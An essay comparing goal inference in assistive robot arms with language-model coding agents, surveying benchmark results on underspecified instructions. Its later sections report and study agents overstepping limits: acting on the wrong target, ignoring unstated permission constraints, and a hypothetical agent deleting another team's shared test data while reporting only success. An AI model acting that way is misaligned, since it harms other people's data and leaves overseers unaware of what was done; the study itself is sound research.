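# Where the analogy between assistive robots and language-model agents breaks down

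## How assistive robots and language-model agents work out what a person wants

Shared autonomy is a way of controlling a robot in which the user's commands and the robot's own plan jointly determine each movement. As early as 1963, Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even when the operator's input was imprecise. Much of the later research concerns robot arms for people with motor impairments, for instance after a spinal cord injury. The user pushes a joystick, software estimates what the user is reaching for, and the arm moves partly as the joystick directs and partly toward the estimated goal. In two decades of user studies, the arm has sometimes headed for the wrong object, and people have sometimes disliked the help even when the arm did exactly the right thing.

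A language-model agent is a language model that carries out an instruction by calling tools (files, terminals, browsers, online services) over many steps, as coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do. Like assistive robots, these agents depend on goal inference, which means estimating what a person wants from commands, actions, words and context, because an instruction rarely spells out everything. Some of the failures found in robotics studies may also occur in agents. However, an agent receives sentences rather than the joystick movements a robot arm receives, and it often works with nobody watching. Because a lesson from robotics may depend on either difference, this section first describes how each system gets from a person's signal to an action.

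### The arm and its joystick

Placing a robot hand anywhere in reach, at any angle, takes six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation. Assistive arms have six or seven (the seventh lets the elbow move while the hand stays put). A typical joystick has only two axes, so the user steers two degrees of freedom at a time and presses a button to switch to the next pair. Each pair is called a control mode. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) used this arrangement for a feeding task, with a two-axis joystick, three modes and a Kinova MICO, a commercial arm for users of powered wheelchairs.

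People who cannot work a joystick may steer with a sip-and-puff switch, which responds to breath, or with switches around the head. These control one dimension at a time, so they need six modes. In *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) had 20 people, eight with spinal cord injuries, do household tasks such as scooping cereal and unscrewing a jar lid through three interfaces. People tended to rate trials with more mode switches as harder.

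Javdani and colleagues considered asking the user of an assistive robot arm to name the goal, but decided against it. Many goals lie on a continuum, such as where exactly to set a cup down or how large a bite to cut, and earlier studies suggested that explicit communication made the collaboration less effective. The arm's software therefore infers the goal from the movements the user makes anyway. A language-model agent, by contrast, starts from an explicit statement of what the user wants.

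The system starts with a list of possible goals, called the candidate-goal set. In the feeding task, the set was three bites of food that a camera on the robot's wrist located on a plate. Each goal has a probability, which the system updates with Bayes' rule after every input. The new probability of a goal is proportional to its old probability times the probability of that input if the goal were the true one. Calculating the probability of an input requires a model of how people steer. Such models commonly assume that people steer roughly efficiently, so the probability of a sequence of inputs falls exponentially as the sequence becomes a less efficient way to reach the goal.

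Suppose the user is initially equally likely to want any of the three bites, and a push to the left has probability 0.6 if the user wants the left bite, 0.3 if the middle one and 0.1 if the right one. After one push to the left, the probabilities that the user wants the left, middle and right bites are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After a second, they are about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Some predictors are cruder, such as one that always picks the object nearest the hand, regardless of where the hand came from.

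Next the system needs a rule for how much the user's command and its own plan each count. Roboticists call this rule arbitration. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that a wide range of earlier methods fit one formula:

executed command = (1 − a) × user command + a × robot command

The weight a ranges from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the robot does. Say the user pushes the robot's hand to the right at 10 cm per second, while the robot's plan for reaching a cup is 4 cm per second to the right and 8 forward. With a at 0.3, the hand moves at 8.2 cm per second to the right and 2.4 forward, which is close to what the user asked for. With a at 0.8, it moves at 5.2 to the right and 6.4 forward, mostly following the robot's plan.

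Dragan and Srinivasa propose that the weight a should depend on confidence in the prediction. One of their measures of confidence is 1 − d/D, where d is the hand's distance from the predicted goal and D is a cutoff beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 cm, a hand 28 cm from the cup gives 0.3 and a hand 8 cm away gives 0.8. The designer must also choose how confidence determines a. Under a timid rule, a rises with confidence up to a ceiling, and the robot never fully takes over. Under an aggressive rule, the robot takes charge as soon as confidence passes a threshold. Older designs are special cases of this scheme. A force field that pushes the hand away from obstacles has a constant a, and an arm that finishes the grasp by itself once it is close uses an a that jumps from 0 to 1.

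Besides blending, *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes schemes that pass control between the person and the robot at set points, and schemes that split the job so that, for example, the person positions the hand while the robot orients it. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still uses the blending formula, for an arm whose candidate goals come from a language model. The system in *SAPS* (2026) also blends, combining a person's commands with the output of a large pretrained robot policy.

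A blending system never evaluates the mixture of the user's command and the robot's plan. If the user steers left around a glass and the robot plans to go right, either path would succeed, but the average may knock the glass over. Javdani and colleagues raise this problem, but they object mainly to the timing of the help. Blending systems generally follow a predict-then-act method, which gives no help until the system judges one goal likely enough, and then helps with that goal. On a crowded plate, that may not happen until near the end of the task.

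Their alternative, hindsight optimization, chooses movements without committing to a goal. For each possible next movement, the software estimates how much cost would remain if each of the three bites were the true goal. It weights these estimates by the current probability of each goal and picks the movement with the lowest expected cost, as if the true goal will be known after the next step. All three bites require the fork to point down, so turning the fork lowers the remaining cost for every goal, and the arm can start on it immediately. When the hand hovers exactly between two cups, any move toward one is a move away from the other, so the arm contributes nothing until the user's input makes one cup more likely. The software can run this calculation 50 times a second.

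### The agent and its tools

A language-model agent runs on a simpler loop. A program sends a language model a text that at first contains little beyond the task description. The model's output may include a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. The program carries out the request, appends the result to the text and sends it to the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool request, which becomes the final report. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) identifies tool use as the key difference from earlier coding assistants, because an agent can look for relevant context itself instead of relying on the editor to assemble it in advance.

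In an invented but ordinary example of the loop, a developer types, "Exporting orders times out for our biggest customers. Please fix it." The agent's context also contains a file of standing notes about the project. The agent searches for the export code, reads it, and finds that it loads every order a customer has ever placed before responding to the browser. The agent then runs the existing tests, which pass despite the problem.

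The agent could now raise the time limit, read the orders in batches, or move the export to a background job that emails the customer a link, which would change what the customer sees. The developer's two sentences do not determine which repair to choose, though the standing notes might. Suppose the agent chooses the background job. It edits four files, runs the tests, gets an error, corrects its mistake and tests again. Then it needs a software package that the project lacks. This developer's settings require approval for new packages, so the agent stops to ask. The developer, who is reading email in another window, clicks yes. The developer probably first learns which repair the agent chose some minutes later, when the agent reports that exports now run in the background and all tests pass.

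The approval prompt is one of the few points in a run like this where the person can exercise authority. A person can set each tool to run freely, to run only with approval each time, or not to run at all. Some agents also let the person interrupt, add guidance and resume. People use these controls to very different degrees. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* describes a range from "vibe coding", with little or no supervision, to professional work, with much closer supervision.

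The agent inferred the developer's goal in the export task, but we can't identify a component that did so. The loop doesn't require a set of candidate goals or a probability for each repair. A model may write out the alternatives before it picks one, but the loop runs equally well without this step, and then the estimate is visible only in the edits. There is also no equivalent of the weight a. The agent selected every action between the instruction and the report, except for one command that the developer could veto. Shared autonomy mixes two sources of control many times a second, whereas here they take turns at long, irregular intervals. This is usually called delegation, which means handing over a task and returning later to the result, with little or no input in between.

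### Earlier comparisons

Few authors compare assistive robots with language-model agents. The most direct comparison is in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025). Anca Dragan, who wrote the blending paper with Srinivasa, is a co-author. The paper starts from the complaint that coding assistants offer large blocks of code, which users accept and then have to repair where the assistant made a wrong assumption. The team expects similar trouble in applications from assistive robotics to autonomous web agents, but gives the comparison only one sentence before returning to code.

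Their remedy is still relevant to the comparison because it avoids inferring goals. They train an assistant to write only the code that a language model can predict with high confidence, and to stop where the text becomes hard to predict, on the theory that a person has a decision to make there. In their study of 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. But those programmers accepted or rejected each suggestion as it appeared, so they were more like a person with a joystick than the developer who is reading email. It is hard to say how much of the result would hold if they had delegated the work.

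Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, compare coding agents with aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. They ask whether Sheridan's account of human supervisory control, which describes how people direct those machines in five stages (plan, teach, monitor, intervene, learn), also fits people who direct coding agents. They doubted from the start that it would suffice, because Sheridan's machines largely executed goals or instructions that a person had specified, whereas a coding agent has more freedom in working out how to do the task. They watched 19 experienced developers work on tasks from their own projects, then had them draw their supervision as a diagram. The result was seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. The developers saw Sheridan's stages before they began drawing, which may have made their diagrams more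 like his, though they were told not to feel bound by them. The study is about how people supervise, whereas most of the research on joystick arms is about how the machine estimates what people want.

In a third, formal attempt, *From Proposal to Execution*, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) split each decision into an action that one party proposes, another party's evaluation of it, and the action that results. Direct human control and full autonomy have no evaluation step. In the advisory case the robot suggests an action and the person may ignore it, and in the authorization case the robot requests approval before it acts. The coding agent's permission prompt looks very much like authorization. The framework also has a variable for the person's attention, so the same proposal can lead to a different outcome when attention is low, which fits a developer who clicks yes while working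 in another window. However, Shekhar and colleagues illustrate the framework with a navigation task in shared autonomy, and they say that an ordinary decision model could express the same things, though less explicitly. The framework supplies a shared notation but does not establish that people evaluate a robot's proposal and an agent's command in the same way.

The remaining work connecting the two fields mostly borrows ideas or components from one for use in the other. Farhadi and colleagues call language models the next frontier for shared autonomy, and Fu and colleagues use one in a robot arm's goal predictor. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) discusses people who override, redirect or halt an agent, in terms familiar to roboticists. None of this work tests whether the two kinds of system fail in the same ways. The comparison has to draw on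 robotics studies that measure seconds and joystick movements, and on studies of language-model agents that look at accepted suggestions and finished code.

### Five failure patterns and a test

From robotics come five ways in which help goes wrong. Each has a cause that one can state separately from the symptom.

Help can come too late because the goal is unclear. In the feeding task, the predict-then-act method assisted for only 31% of the time on average, and its first help came after 29.4 seconds. This happened because the method withholds help below a confidence threshold, and joystick inputs distinguish neighbouring goals only near the end. The delay was especially unfortunate because the difficult part of the task, turning the fork to face down, came at the beginning.

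The system can also confidently steer toward the wrong goal. Dragan and Srinivasa caused this deliberately by pairing a predictor that always chose the nearest object with a task in which the user wanted the farther one. When the arm assisted aggressively, it moved toward the wrong object. This happens because the system gives heavy weight to a mistaken estimate, and the mistake can reinforce itself. If the predictor treats the robot hand's actual motion as evidence, the robot's own movement toward a goal raises its estimate of that goal's probability. To avoid this, Javdani and colleagues compute their probabilities from the user's inputs alone.

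A different failure occurs when the user's true goal is missing from the list of candidate goals. In a standard system, a designer fixes this list beforehand, often as the positions of nearby objects. The probabilities on the list must add up to one, so if the user wants to wipe the table and the list holds only a cup and a plate, the system treats every wiping motion as evidence about the cup or the plate. More data cannot raise the probability of a goal that is not on the list. The system of Fu and colleagues returns full control to the user when the inputs fit none of the proposed goals.

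Assistance can also resist the user's corrections. With hindsight optimization in the feeding task, the arm sometimes had the right bite but a slightly wrong estimate of its position. Users tried to nudge the fork into place, and the arm kept moving it back, because the nudges changed the probabilities of the three bites but not the position estimate. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that blending cannot trap a user in one spot permanently unless the robot opposes every input in exactly the right proportion. However, the user may still have to push against the arm the whole way.

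Finally, an assistant can take more control than the user wants, even when it has the right goal and speeds up the task. This is called over-assistance. In an object-grasping study by Javdani and colleagues, one participant acknowledged that the more active method was faster but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". The problem arises because people value their sense of agency, the experience of causing and controlling an outcome. Better goal prediction would not by itself restore that sense.

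Each of the five patterns carries over to language-model agents only if its cause, and not just its symptom, is also present in them. A developer may wait twenty minutes for an agent to finish, much as the person at the plate waited for the arm to help. But the arm was idle because its confidence had not reached a threshold, while the agent may be working the entire time. Letting the arm act on whatever its candidate goals have in common fixes its delay, but the same change would not help an agent that is already working.

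The test can also reveal a similarity when the symptoms look different. In the export task, the developer saw only a tidy report with passing tests. But if the customers needed their file immediately, the agent had relied entirely on a mistaken estimate, which is also what sent the robot arm to the wrong object. The arm's user could see the error within seconds and push back, while the developer finds it when reading the changes or when a customer complains. The lesson still applies because the cause is the same, but it changes form because the person encounters the problem at a different time.

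## What a joystick signal and a sentence each reveal about the goal

In the feeding task, the predict-then-act method gave its first help late because a joystick movement carries little information about the goal. A language-model agent starts from a sentence, which can carry far more, so it should avoid this delay for some parts of what a person wants, though not for others.

### How movement becomes evidence

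Dragan and Srinivasa turn the assumption that people steer roughly efficiently into a formula, in which a detour on the way to a goal counts as evidence against that goal:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−detour)

detour = cost of the path so far + cost of the best route from here to the goal − cost of the best route from the start to the goal

The left side is the probability of a goal given the path. P(goal) is the goal's probability before the path is observed, and exp(−detour) shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit of detour. ∝ means "is proportional to", so the system calculates the right side for every candidate goal and then scales the results so they add up to one. Dragan and Srinivasa derive this short form for quadratic costs, such as the sum of squared speeds along the path. With plain distance as the cost, you can do the sum by hand.

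Suppose a cup stands 20 cm ahead of the robot's hand and 10 cm to the right, and a bottle stands 40 cm straight ahead. The user is equally likely to want either at first, and every 5 cm of detour on the way to an object divides the odds that the user wants it by e (about 2.7). The user then moves the hand 20 cm straight ahead. The cup is now 10 cm away and the bottle 20 cm, so a predictor that always picks the nearest object would choose the cup. But reaching the cup this way takes 30 cm of travel instead of 22.4 cm, a detour of 7.6 cm, while the path to the bottle has no detour. The probability that the user wants the bottle therefore rises from 50% to about 82%.

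Dragan and Srinivasa also tested whether the path helps with real steering. They took recordings of eight people guiding an arm toward the farther of two objects and ran both kinds of predictor on every point of each recording. The path-based predictor identified the right object for a significantly larger share of the time. The test put the nearest-object rule at a disadvantage, since the nearest object was always the wrong one. They estimated that a fair mix of targets would raise that rule's success rate by almost 0.5 on average, but that the path-based predictor would still do better.

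The method can't tell goals apart when they line up and the hand moves straight towards them. If a glass stands 20 cm straight ahead and a bottle 40 cm, a straight push involves no detour for either, so the two stay equally likely until the hand reaches the glass. If the hand has instead gone 15 cm forward and strayed 3 cm to the side, the detour is 1.1 cm for the glass and 0.5 cm for the bottle, so the method slightly favours the bottle even if the user wants the glass. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that people make the same mistake in a crowded room, when somebody near the front intercepts a guest who was heading for a friend at the back.

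The assumption that people steer efficiently is only roughly right. Some of the eight participants moved one joint at a time to divide up the problem, and people differed in how they went around obstacles. When the arm assisted aggressively, people also steered less precisely, and the predictors found the right goal less often.

### Three bites of food

How much each movement reveals is easiest to see in a simplified version of the feeding task. Three bites lie on a plate and each is equally likely, so each starts at 33%. Assume that every joystick sample (one reading of the stick's position) is 1.2 times as probable if the user wants the true bite as it would be if the user wanted either of the others. After n samples, Bayes' rule gives

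P(true bite) = 1.2ⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + 2)

One sample raises the probability from 33% to 37.5%. Five samples raise it to 55%, ten to 76%, and it takes sixteen to reach 90%.

Information theory measures this uncertainty in bits. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely options, and choosing among three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The first joystick sample removes less than a hundredth of a bit. All sixteen together remove about one bit, leaving more than half a bit. The words "the left one" remove the full 1.6 bits at once, if the listener hears them correctly and agrees on which bite is on the left.

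At 50 samples a second, a joystick would produce sixteen samples in about a third of a second, but the arm in the feeding study took almost half a minute to reach its threshold. The sixteen-sample calculation greatly overestimates how much the joystick reveals, partly because it treats every sample as new evidence. A person who pushes the stick to the left for one second has made one decision, and the 50 readings of that push largely repeat each other. A predictor that treated them as independent would become confident much too soon.

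How much a push reveals also depends on the angle between the bites. From half a metre away, two bites that lie 5 cm apart side by side differ in direction by only about 6 degrees, so a push toward one is nearly a push toward the other. From 10 cm away, they differ by about 27 degrees. If the bites lie in the same direction, the ratio of 1.2 to 1 becomes 1 to 1, and each bite still has a probability of 33% after a thousand samples.

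Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, note that people with severe impairments often rely on switches, which produce sparse signals and jagged motion that carry less direct information about what the user wants. The robot therefore has the least information about the goals of the people who most need its help. Some control modes also reveal more than others. If two cups stand side by side on a table, moving the robot's hand sideways indicates which cup the user wants, while lowering it brings it closer to both.

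Gopinath and Argall built a button based on this observation. When the user presses it, the software simulates a short movement in both directions along each dimension, calculates how far apart the goal probabilities would move, and switches to the control mode with the largest total. Eight people tried it on a Kinova MICO arm, with a joystick and with switches around the head. They had to use the button at least once per trial. With the head switches, they made significantly fewer button presses overall when this button was available than when it wasn't. Completion times did not differ, and people succeeded in 148 of 160 trials with the button and 94 of 96 without it, so the main evidence in its favor is the saved effort. Participants pressed it mostly early in a trial, when there was the least evidence about their goal. Sometimes, though, they pressed it and then changed modes by hand without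 moving the arm, which gave the predictor no new evidence.

### What happened in the feeding study

Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 people for the feeding study and compared four control methods: steering without help, a predict-then-act method, hindsight optimization and full autonomy.

Under the predict-then-act method, the robot spent most of the time waiting, even though there were only three possible goals and almost no clutter. While the user turned the fork to point down, which every bite required, the joystick gave almost no evidence about which bite the user wanted, so even a robot with a better predictor would probably have had to wait.

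Participants did, however, tell the experimenters aloud which bite they wanted, long before the software had enough evidence to start helping. The predictor did not use this information. Leaving it out made sense in an experiment about inference from movement, and an arm with no microphone would lack it too. But the omission affects how to interpret the comparison between methods. Taking their experiments together, Javdani and colleagues report that hindsight optimization reached goals faster than predict-then-act methods and needed less input from the user. If the software had received the name of the bite, the predict-then-act method could have helped from the first second, and much of the reason to spread help over three bites would have disappeared. Robots that take spoken instructions have other problems, but they probably don't need half a minute to identify which bite the user wants.

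Even if the users in this study had been able to name the bite they wanted, the arm would still have pulled the fork back whenever its estimate of that bite's position was slightly wrong. Suppose the camera's estimate could be off by up to 1 cm in any direction along the plate, and the fork had to land in the correct square, about 2 mm on a side. Identifying that square among 100 possible ones takes 6.6 bits, about four times as much information as choosing the bite. The users could see where the food was and supplied this information with every nudge, but the software did not use it.

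So the same joystick worked poorly for choosing among bites and well for correcting the fork. Speech would have been better suited to choosing, since "the left one" takes a second to say. But few people could describe a 4 mm error in words, and they would have to do it again after the fork moved.

### The case against asking for the goal

The roboticists did not ask users to name the goal, partly because many goals lie on a continuum. A 100 by 60 cm table has 6,000 places for a cup, to the nearest centimetre, and specifying one takes about 12.6 bits. The phrase "near the right-hand corner" might narrow this to a 30 by 20 cm area, which provides 3.3 bits and leaves 9.2. The user can easily convey the rest by steering, because each push of the joystick only has to improve on what the user sees at that moment.

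This argument has limited force for office and coding tasks, where typing a short name can pick out one file, function, customer or date exactly from thousands of others. The developer who reported the slow export did not need to steer an agent toward the export code. But some goals in this kind of work lie on a continuum, such as how formal a letter should sound, how much to cut from a report, or how a page should look. "A bit shorter" is about as imprecise as "near the corner". People often settle these questions the way the arm's user does, by looking at a result and asking for a change.

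A second argument is that explicit communication burdens the user. Javdani and colleagues cite three works for the claim that it makes collaboration less effective. Goodrich and Olsen (2003), in *Seven principles of efficient human robot interaction*, compile lessons from their evaluations of robot interfaces. Design Principles FTW's *7 Principles of Efficient Human Robot Interaction* (2021) lists the first principle as switching interfaces and autonomy modes implicitly, on the grounds that attention is a major bottleneck. This principle concerns modes more than goals, but a person who has to announce a goal while steering must also divide their attention. *Shared control for intelligent wheelchairs* proposes implicitly estimating the intention of drivers who lack the fine control needed to dock at a table or pass through a door.

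The third work does not fit the claim as well. Green, Billinghurst and colleagues (2008), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, call a common frame of reference vital for effective communication, and they propose a "spatial dialogue" in which augmented reality overlays graphics on the person's view of the world. That reads more like a case for better explicit communication than for doing without it. Demeester, in a thesis on powered wheelchairs, likewise attributes the difficulty to the interface, since traditional wheelchair controls make it hard to specify the task accurately. Dragan and Srinivasa also concede that a user might specify the goal, including the exact grasp, through a graphical interface. They mention an experiment by You and Hauser in which users with a complex motion-planning problem in simulation preferred to only click on the goal and let the robot do the rest.

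These works therefore seem to provide little evidence that stating a goal is a burden in itself. The argument is stronger if we consider who uses the arm. Some people with motor impairments cannot speak clearly or click on a screen, and nobody can comfortably give spoken orders while chewing. Cost matters too. Gopinath and Argall considered richer sensors but relied on control commands alone, because users are more likely to adopt an add-on that is cheap and nearly invisible.

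Little of this applies directly to the developer. The person at the plate has to steer the arm anyway, so a spoken command is extra work. The developer isn't steering, and the two typed sentences replace the whole job of finding and repairing the fault. Writing instructions becomes a burden when the developer tries to say everything that matters. Naming the export takes a few words, but specifying the repair, the packages the agent may add and what customers should see could take a page, and the developer won't think of some of it until later. Experiments with vague instructions have measured what happens when people leave such details out.

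The last argument is that people change their minds. Dragan and Srinivasa describe prediction from motion as natural, fast and seamless, and say that it lets a user easily switch to another object or grasp. A user who no longer wants the cup pushes toward the bottle. Newman (2024) makes a related argument in a doctoral thesis about how researchers collect people's preferences. They often do this outside the task, by asking people which solution they think they would prefer in abstract situations. Newman objects that this can be burdensome, that the answers may not match what people want while they are acting, and that it misses changes caused by the collaboration itself.

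However, a predictor can only follow a user's change of goal from their movement if it discards old evidence. In a simulation by Gopinath and Argall, an artificial user headed for one of three to five goals and switched goals along the way. Across 500 trials, the path-based method of Dragan and Srinivasa identified the current goal 59% of the time, while two methods that allow for a changing goal each identified it 87% of the time. This is probably because the path-based method measures detours from the original starting point, so a path that was efficient for the old goal continues to count against the new one. The simulated user steered in noisy straight lines, which real users often don't, so the gap between the methods is more informative than the percentages.

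This argument is nearly as strong for agents. The developer might realize only after seeing the finished background job that customers need their file immediately. Asking at the start might not have revealed this, because the developer had never thought about it. When a person steers an arm with a joystick, a change in what they want shows up in the signal the arm is already receiving, but a developer has to notice that something is wrong, decide to interrupt and write another message.

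### One message and a whole task

Comparing single signals overstates how much more a sentence reveals about the goal than a joystick sample does. If the shop's software consists of 1,000 functions and the export is one of them, the developer's first sentence supplied about 10 bits about where the problem lies, more than a thousand times what the first joystick sample supplied about the bites. But the agent also had to choose among three repairs. If these were equally likely beforehand, that choice required 1.6 bits, the same as choosing among the three bites, and the developer's two sentences supplied roughly none of them.

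For the rest of the run, the developer's only input was one click to approve a software package. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and this one was about the package. The request might have hinted to the developer that the agent was building something larger than expected, but the click gave the agent almost no evidence about which repair the developer wanted.

The arm's user, by contrast, keeps watching and supplying evidence through the joystick. Each sample reveals very little about the goal, and for a long stretch the samples may not show at all which bite the user wants. But the signal becomes more informative as the hand gets closer to the food. Near the end, the user conveys information that no one could have put into an opening command, such as the food's exact position. The arm may not use that information, as participants in the feeding study found.

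A joystick user cannot send 10 bits at once, but the developer could at any moment. Typing "keep the download immediate" would rule out the background job. The channel between developer and agent has plenty of capacity but is unused for most of the task.

Waiting is therefore more useful to the arm than to the agent. An arm that waits ten seconds will usually have more evidence about the user's goal, because the user keeps steering, but an agent that waits ten minutes gets nothing new from a developer who is reading email. The agent can look for evidence elsewhere, such as in the project's standing notes or the team's repairs of similar faults, and this may well favour one repair. If it doesn't, the agent will have no more evidence about the developer's wishes at the end of the run than at the start, unless it asks.

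## What written instructions leave unsaid

An agent that receives written instructions can still face the problem shared autonomy was built to solve. In the export task, the developer described the fault in two sentences but didn't specify the repair. Researchers call an instruction underspecified when it leaves out information needed to do what the person wants. Since 2025, several teams have measured how much underspecification lowers the performance of language-model agents, and how much of that loss the agents recover by asking questions.

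### Four gaps in one instruction

Suppose the same developer now types, "Clean up the old test files." "Test files" may mean the automated tests, the sample orders that those tests load, or leftovers from somebody's experiments. "Old" may mean untouched for two years, or written for a feature the shop has since dropped. The agent can often narrow down which files the developer means by looking through the project. For instance, it may find only one folder of tests that nothing uses any more.

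Looking at the folder helps the agent less in working out what would count as success. The folder looks the same whether the developer wants to delete the files, archive them, or get them running again.

The instruction also leaves out how to do the job properly. Many teams would expect the agent to put the deletions in a separate change that a colleague can review, and to keep at least one test of the checkout page. The project's standing notes may cover these expectations.

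Limits of permission set what the agent may touch, even when touching more would give a tidier result. Say another team's tests load the same sample orders from a shared server. Deleting the orders from that server could count as cleaning up old test files, but the developer may not have meant to allow it, or may not have the authority to.

If "old test files" has three plausible readings, "clean up" has three, and the method and the permission have two possibilities each, the instruction fits 36 different jobs. If all are equally likely, picking one takes 5.2 bits of information, more than three times what the arm needed to choose among three bites. In practice they won't be equally likely, and experiments can measure how well agents pick the right one.

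### What missing information costs

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from the instructions for long tasks and measured how much worse agents did. They took the tasks from three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). MCP-Atlas requires agents to combine many online tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work such as payroll, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of real problems in large codebases. A language model split each instruction into pieces, labelled each piece as goal, constraint, input or background context, and deleted one or two of them. The team then ran agents on the shortened instructions and sorted the instructions by whether agents always failed, sometimes succeeded or reliably succeeded. The final set contains 285 shortened instructions.

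The table shows the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts, averaged over five models (four for SWE-Bench Pro), including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the last column, the agent could ask a simulated user questions.

| Benchmark | Full instruction | Information removed | Information removed, agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
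| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

These drops don't measure how often ordinary instructions fail. Half of the MCP-Atlas instructions were included because agents failed on them in every trial run. For the other two benchmarks, the first column also covers fewer tasks than there are shortened instructions in the rest of the row, so the comparison is rougher.

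The kind of missing information also mattered, though not in the same way on every benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, all four models did much better without an input, such as the location of a file, than without part of the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 91% of the instructions that lacked an input and 64% of those that lacked part of the goal. On MCP-Atlas, it succeeded on 35% of both kinds. The SWE-Bench Pro percentages imply only 23 instructions with a missing input, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a gap makes sense, because an agent can find a file by searching the codebase and can't learn what the developer would accept in the same way.

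Searching for what an instruction leaves out only works if the search turns up one candidate. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports experiments with instructions for running and maintaining software systems. When agents acted, an unclear target was the main reason they went beyond the intended scope. Vague wording about the action did less harm, because agents could recover from it when only one target fitted. When the target was missing, they picked something plausible from their surroundings and acted on the wrong thing. The same instruction is therefore riskier in a project with three folders of old tests than in a project with one.

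The constraints that Pu and colleagues removed are mostly thresholds, dates and methods, which have little to do with permission. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses permission more directly, since its constraints cover permitted actions, access rules and approvals. Each of its 48 tasks has seven versions, one complete and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, worked on every version in four harnesses (the programs that run the agent's loop), for 20,160 runs in total.

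With complete instructions, the agents finished 77.0% of runs and followed the constraints in 98.7%. When the goal was missing, they finished only 13.8%. When the constraints were missing, they finished 77.5%, about as many as with complete instructions, but they followed the constraints in only 4.7% of runs, and they never did both in the same run.

The 4.7% sounds worse than it is, because Huang and colleagues scored the agents against rules the agents had never received and supplied tools that broke those rules. An agent that used one of these tools may have had no reason to think it was off limits. The completion rates are more informative. When instructions leave out a goal, the work usually stops and the person notices, whereas an agent that hasn't been told about a limit can still finish. If the agent deletes the other team's sample orders, the developer reads only that the old test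 files are gone.

A vague detail in an instruction can hurt an agent's performance more than a missing one. Pu and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on the office tasks, either deleting a detail or replacing it with a phrase like "the file". The agent succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% of tasks when the detail was deleted and on 19.2% when it was made vague. The researchers suggest that agents may notice a missing detail but make confident, wrong assumptions about a vague phrase.

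In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) found a similar pattern in short programming problems. They rewrote 750 problems by removing the goal, removing technical premises, or replacing a precise term with a vague one, such as "clean up". GPT-4o, now an old model, solved 89% of problems with the clarified text and 9% without it. It did worst on problems with vague terms, solving 6.7%, compared with 9.8% for missing goals and 10.4% for missing premises.

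Huang and colleagues found the opposite. Their agents succeeded in 25.0% of runs with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% of runs with a missing one. This is probably because the ambiguous versions still gave a broad goal or several possible outcomes, so an agent that picks one will sometimes be right. "Clean up" narrows the options very little, and an agent can easily read it as a complete instruction.

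### What the surroundings and past sessions supply

Experiments that delete information may make agents look more helpless than they are, because agents rarely have only a single sentence to go on. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 coding tasks, each of which opened with a deliberately vague message. A simulated developer, modelled on the short, casual messages of real users, then revealed the requirements one by one. Each agent wrote a plan before writing any code, and some models' plans covered more than 80% of the goals, most of which the developer had not yet stated. The team thinks the language model that graded the plans was generous, but even so, these models inferred a lot from a vague request.

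The agents nevertheless did much worse than with full instructions. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% of tasks solved to 24.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 50.7% to 26.7%. When the team classified the reasons for failure, about a third were programming bugs, another third were requirements the developer had stated but the agent forgot, and about 14% were misunderstandings and bad assumptions. For these models, keeping track of what a person says along the way seems to be at least as hard as guessing what the person left out.

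Coding agents can also avoid some questions by reading the codebase. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to shorten 500 real reports of software problems, then let agents question a simulated user who had the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked about what it couldn't find there. It needed about four questions per report, while Qwen 3 Coder, an open model from Alibaba, needed six to get a similar amount of information. Newer models also depended less on the user to tell them which files to change. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of problems when the user told it the file locations and 38% when it didn't get them. For Sonnet 4 the figures were 67% and 61%. The agents chose when to ask for locations, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the idea that stronger models can find the right files without help.

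Memory of earlier sessions might help an assistant infer the standard of success. If the developer has always meant "archive" by "clean up", an assistant that remembers this doesn't have to ask. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, tested this with simulated users who left out the same sort of detail every time. A user might say "normalize" and always mean expressing each number as a distance from the average, never rescaling the numbers to lie between 0 and 1. The study gave twelve models 300 new requests, with and without transcripts of five earlier sessions with the same user. With the transcripts, the share of problems the models solved in their first reply rose by 15.6 percentage points on average. The share they solved within eight turns rose by only 6.8 points, so the transcripts mostly reduced the amount of conversation needed.

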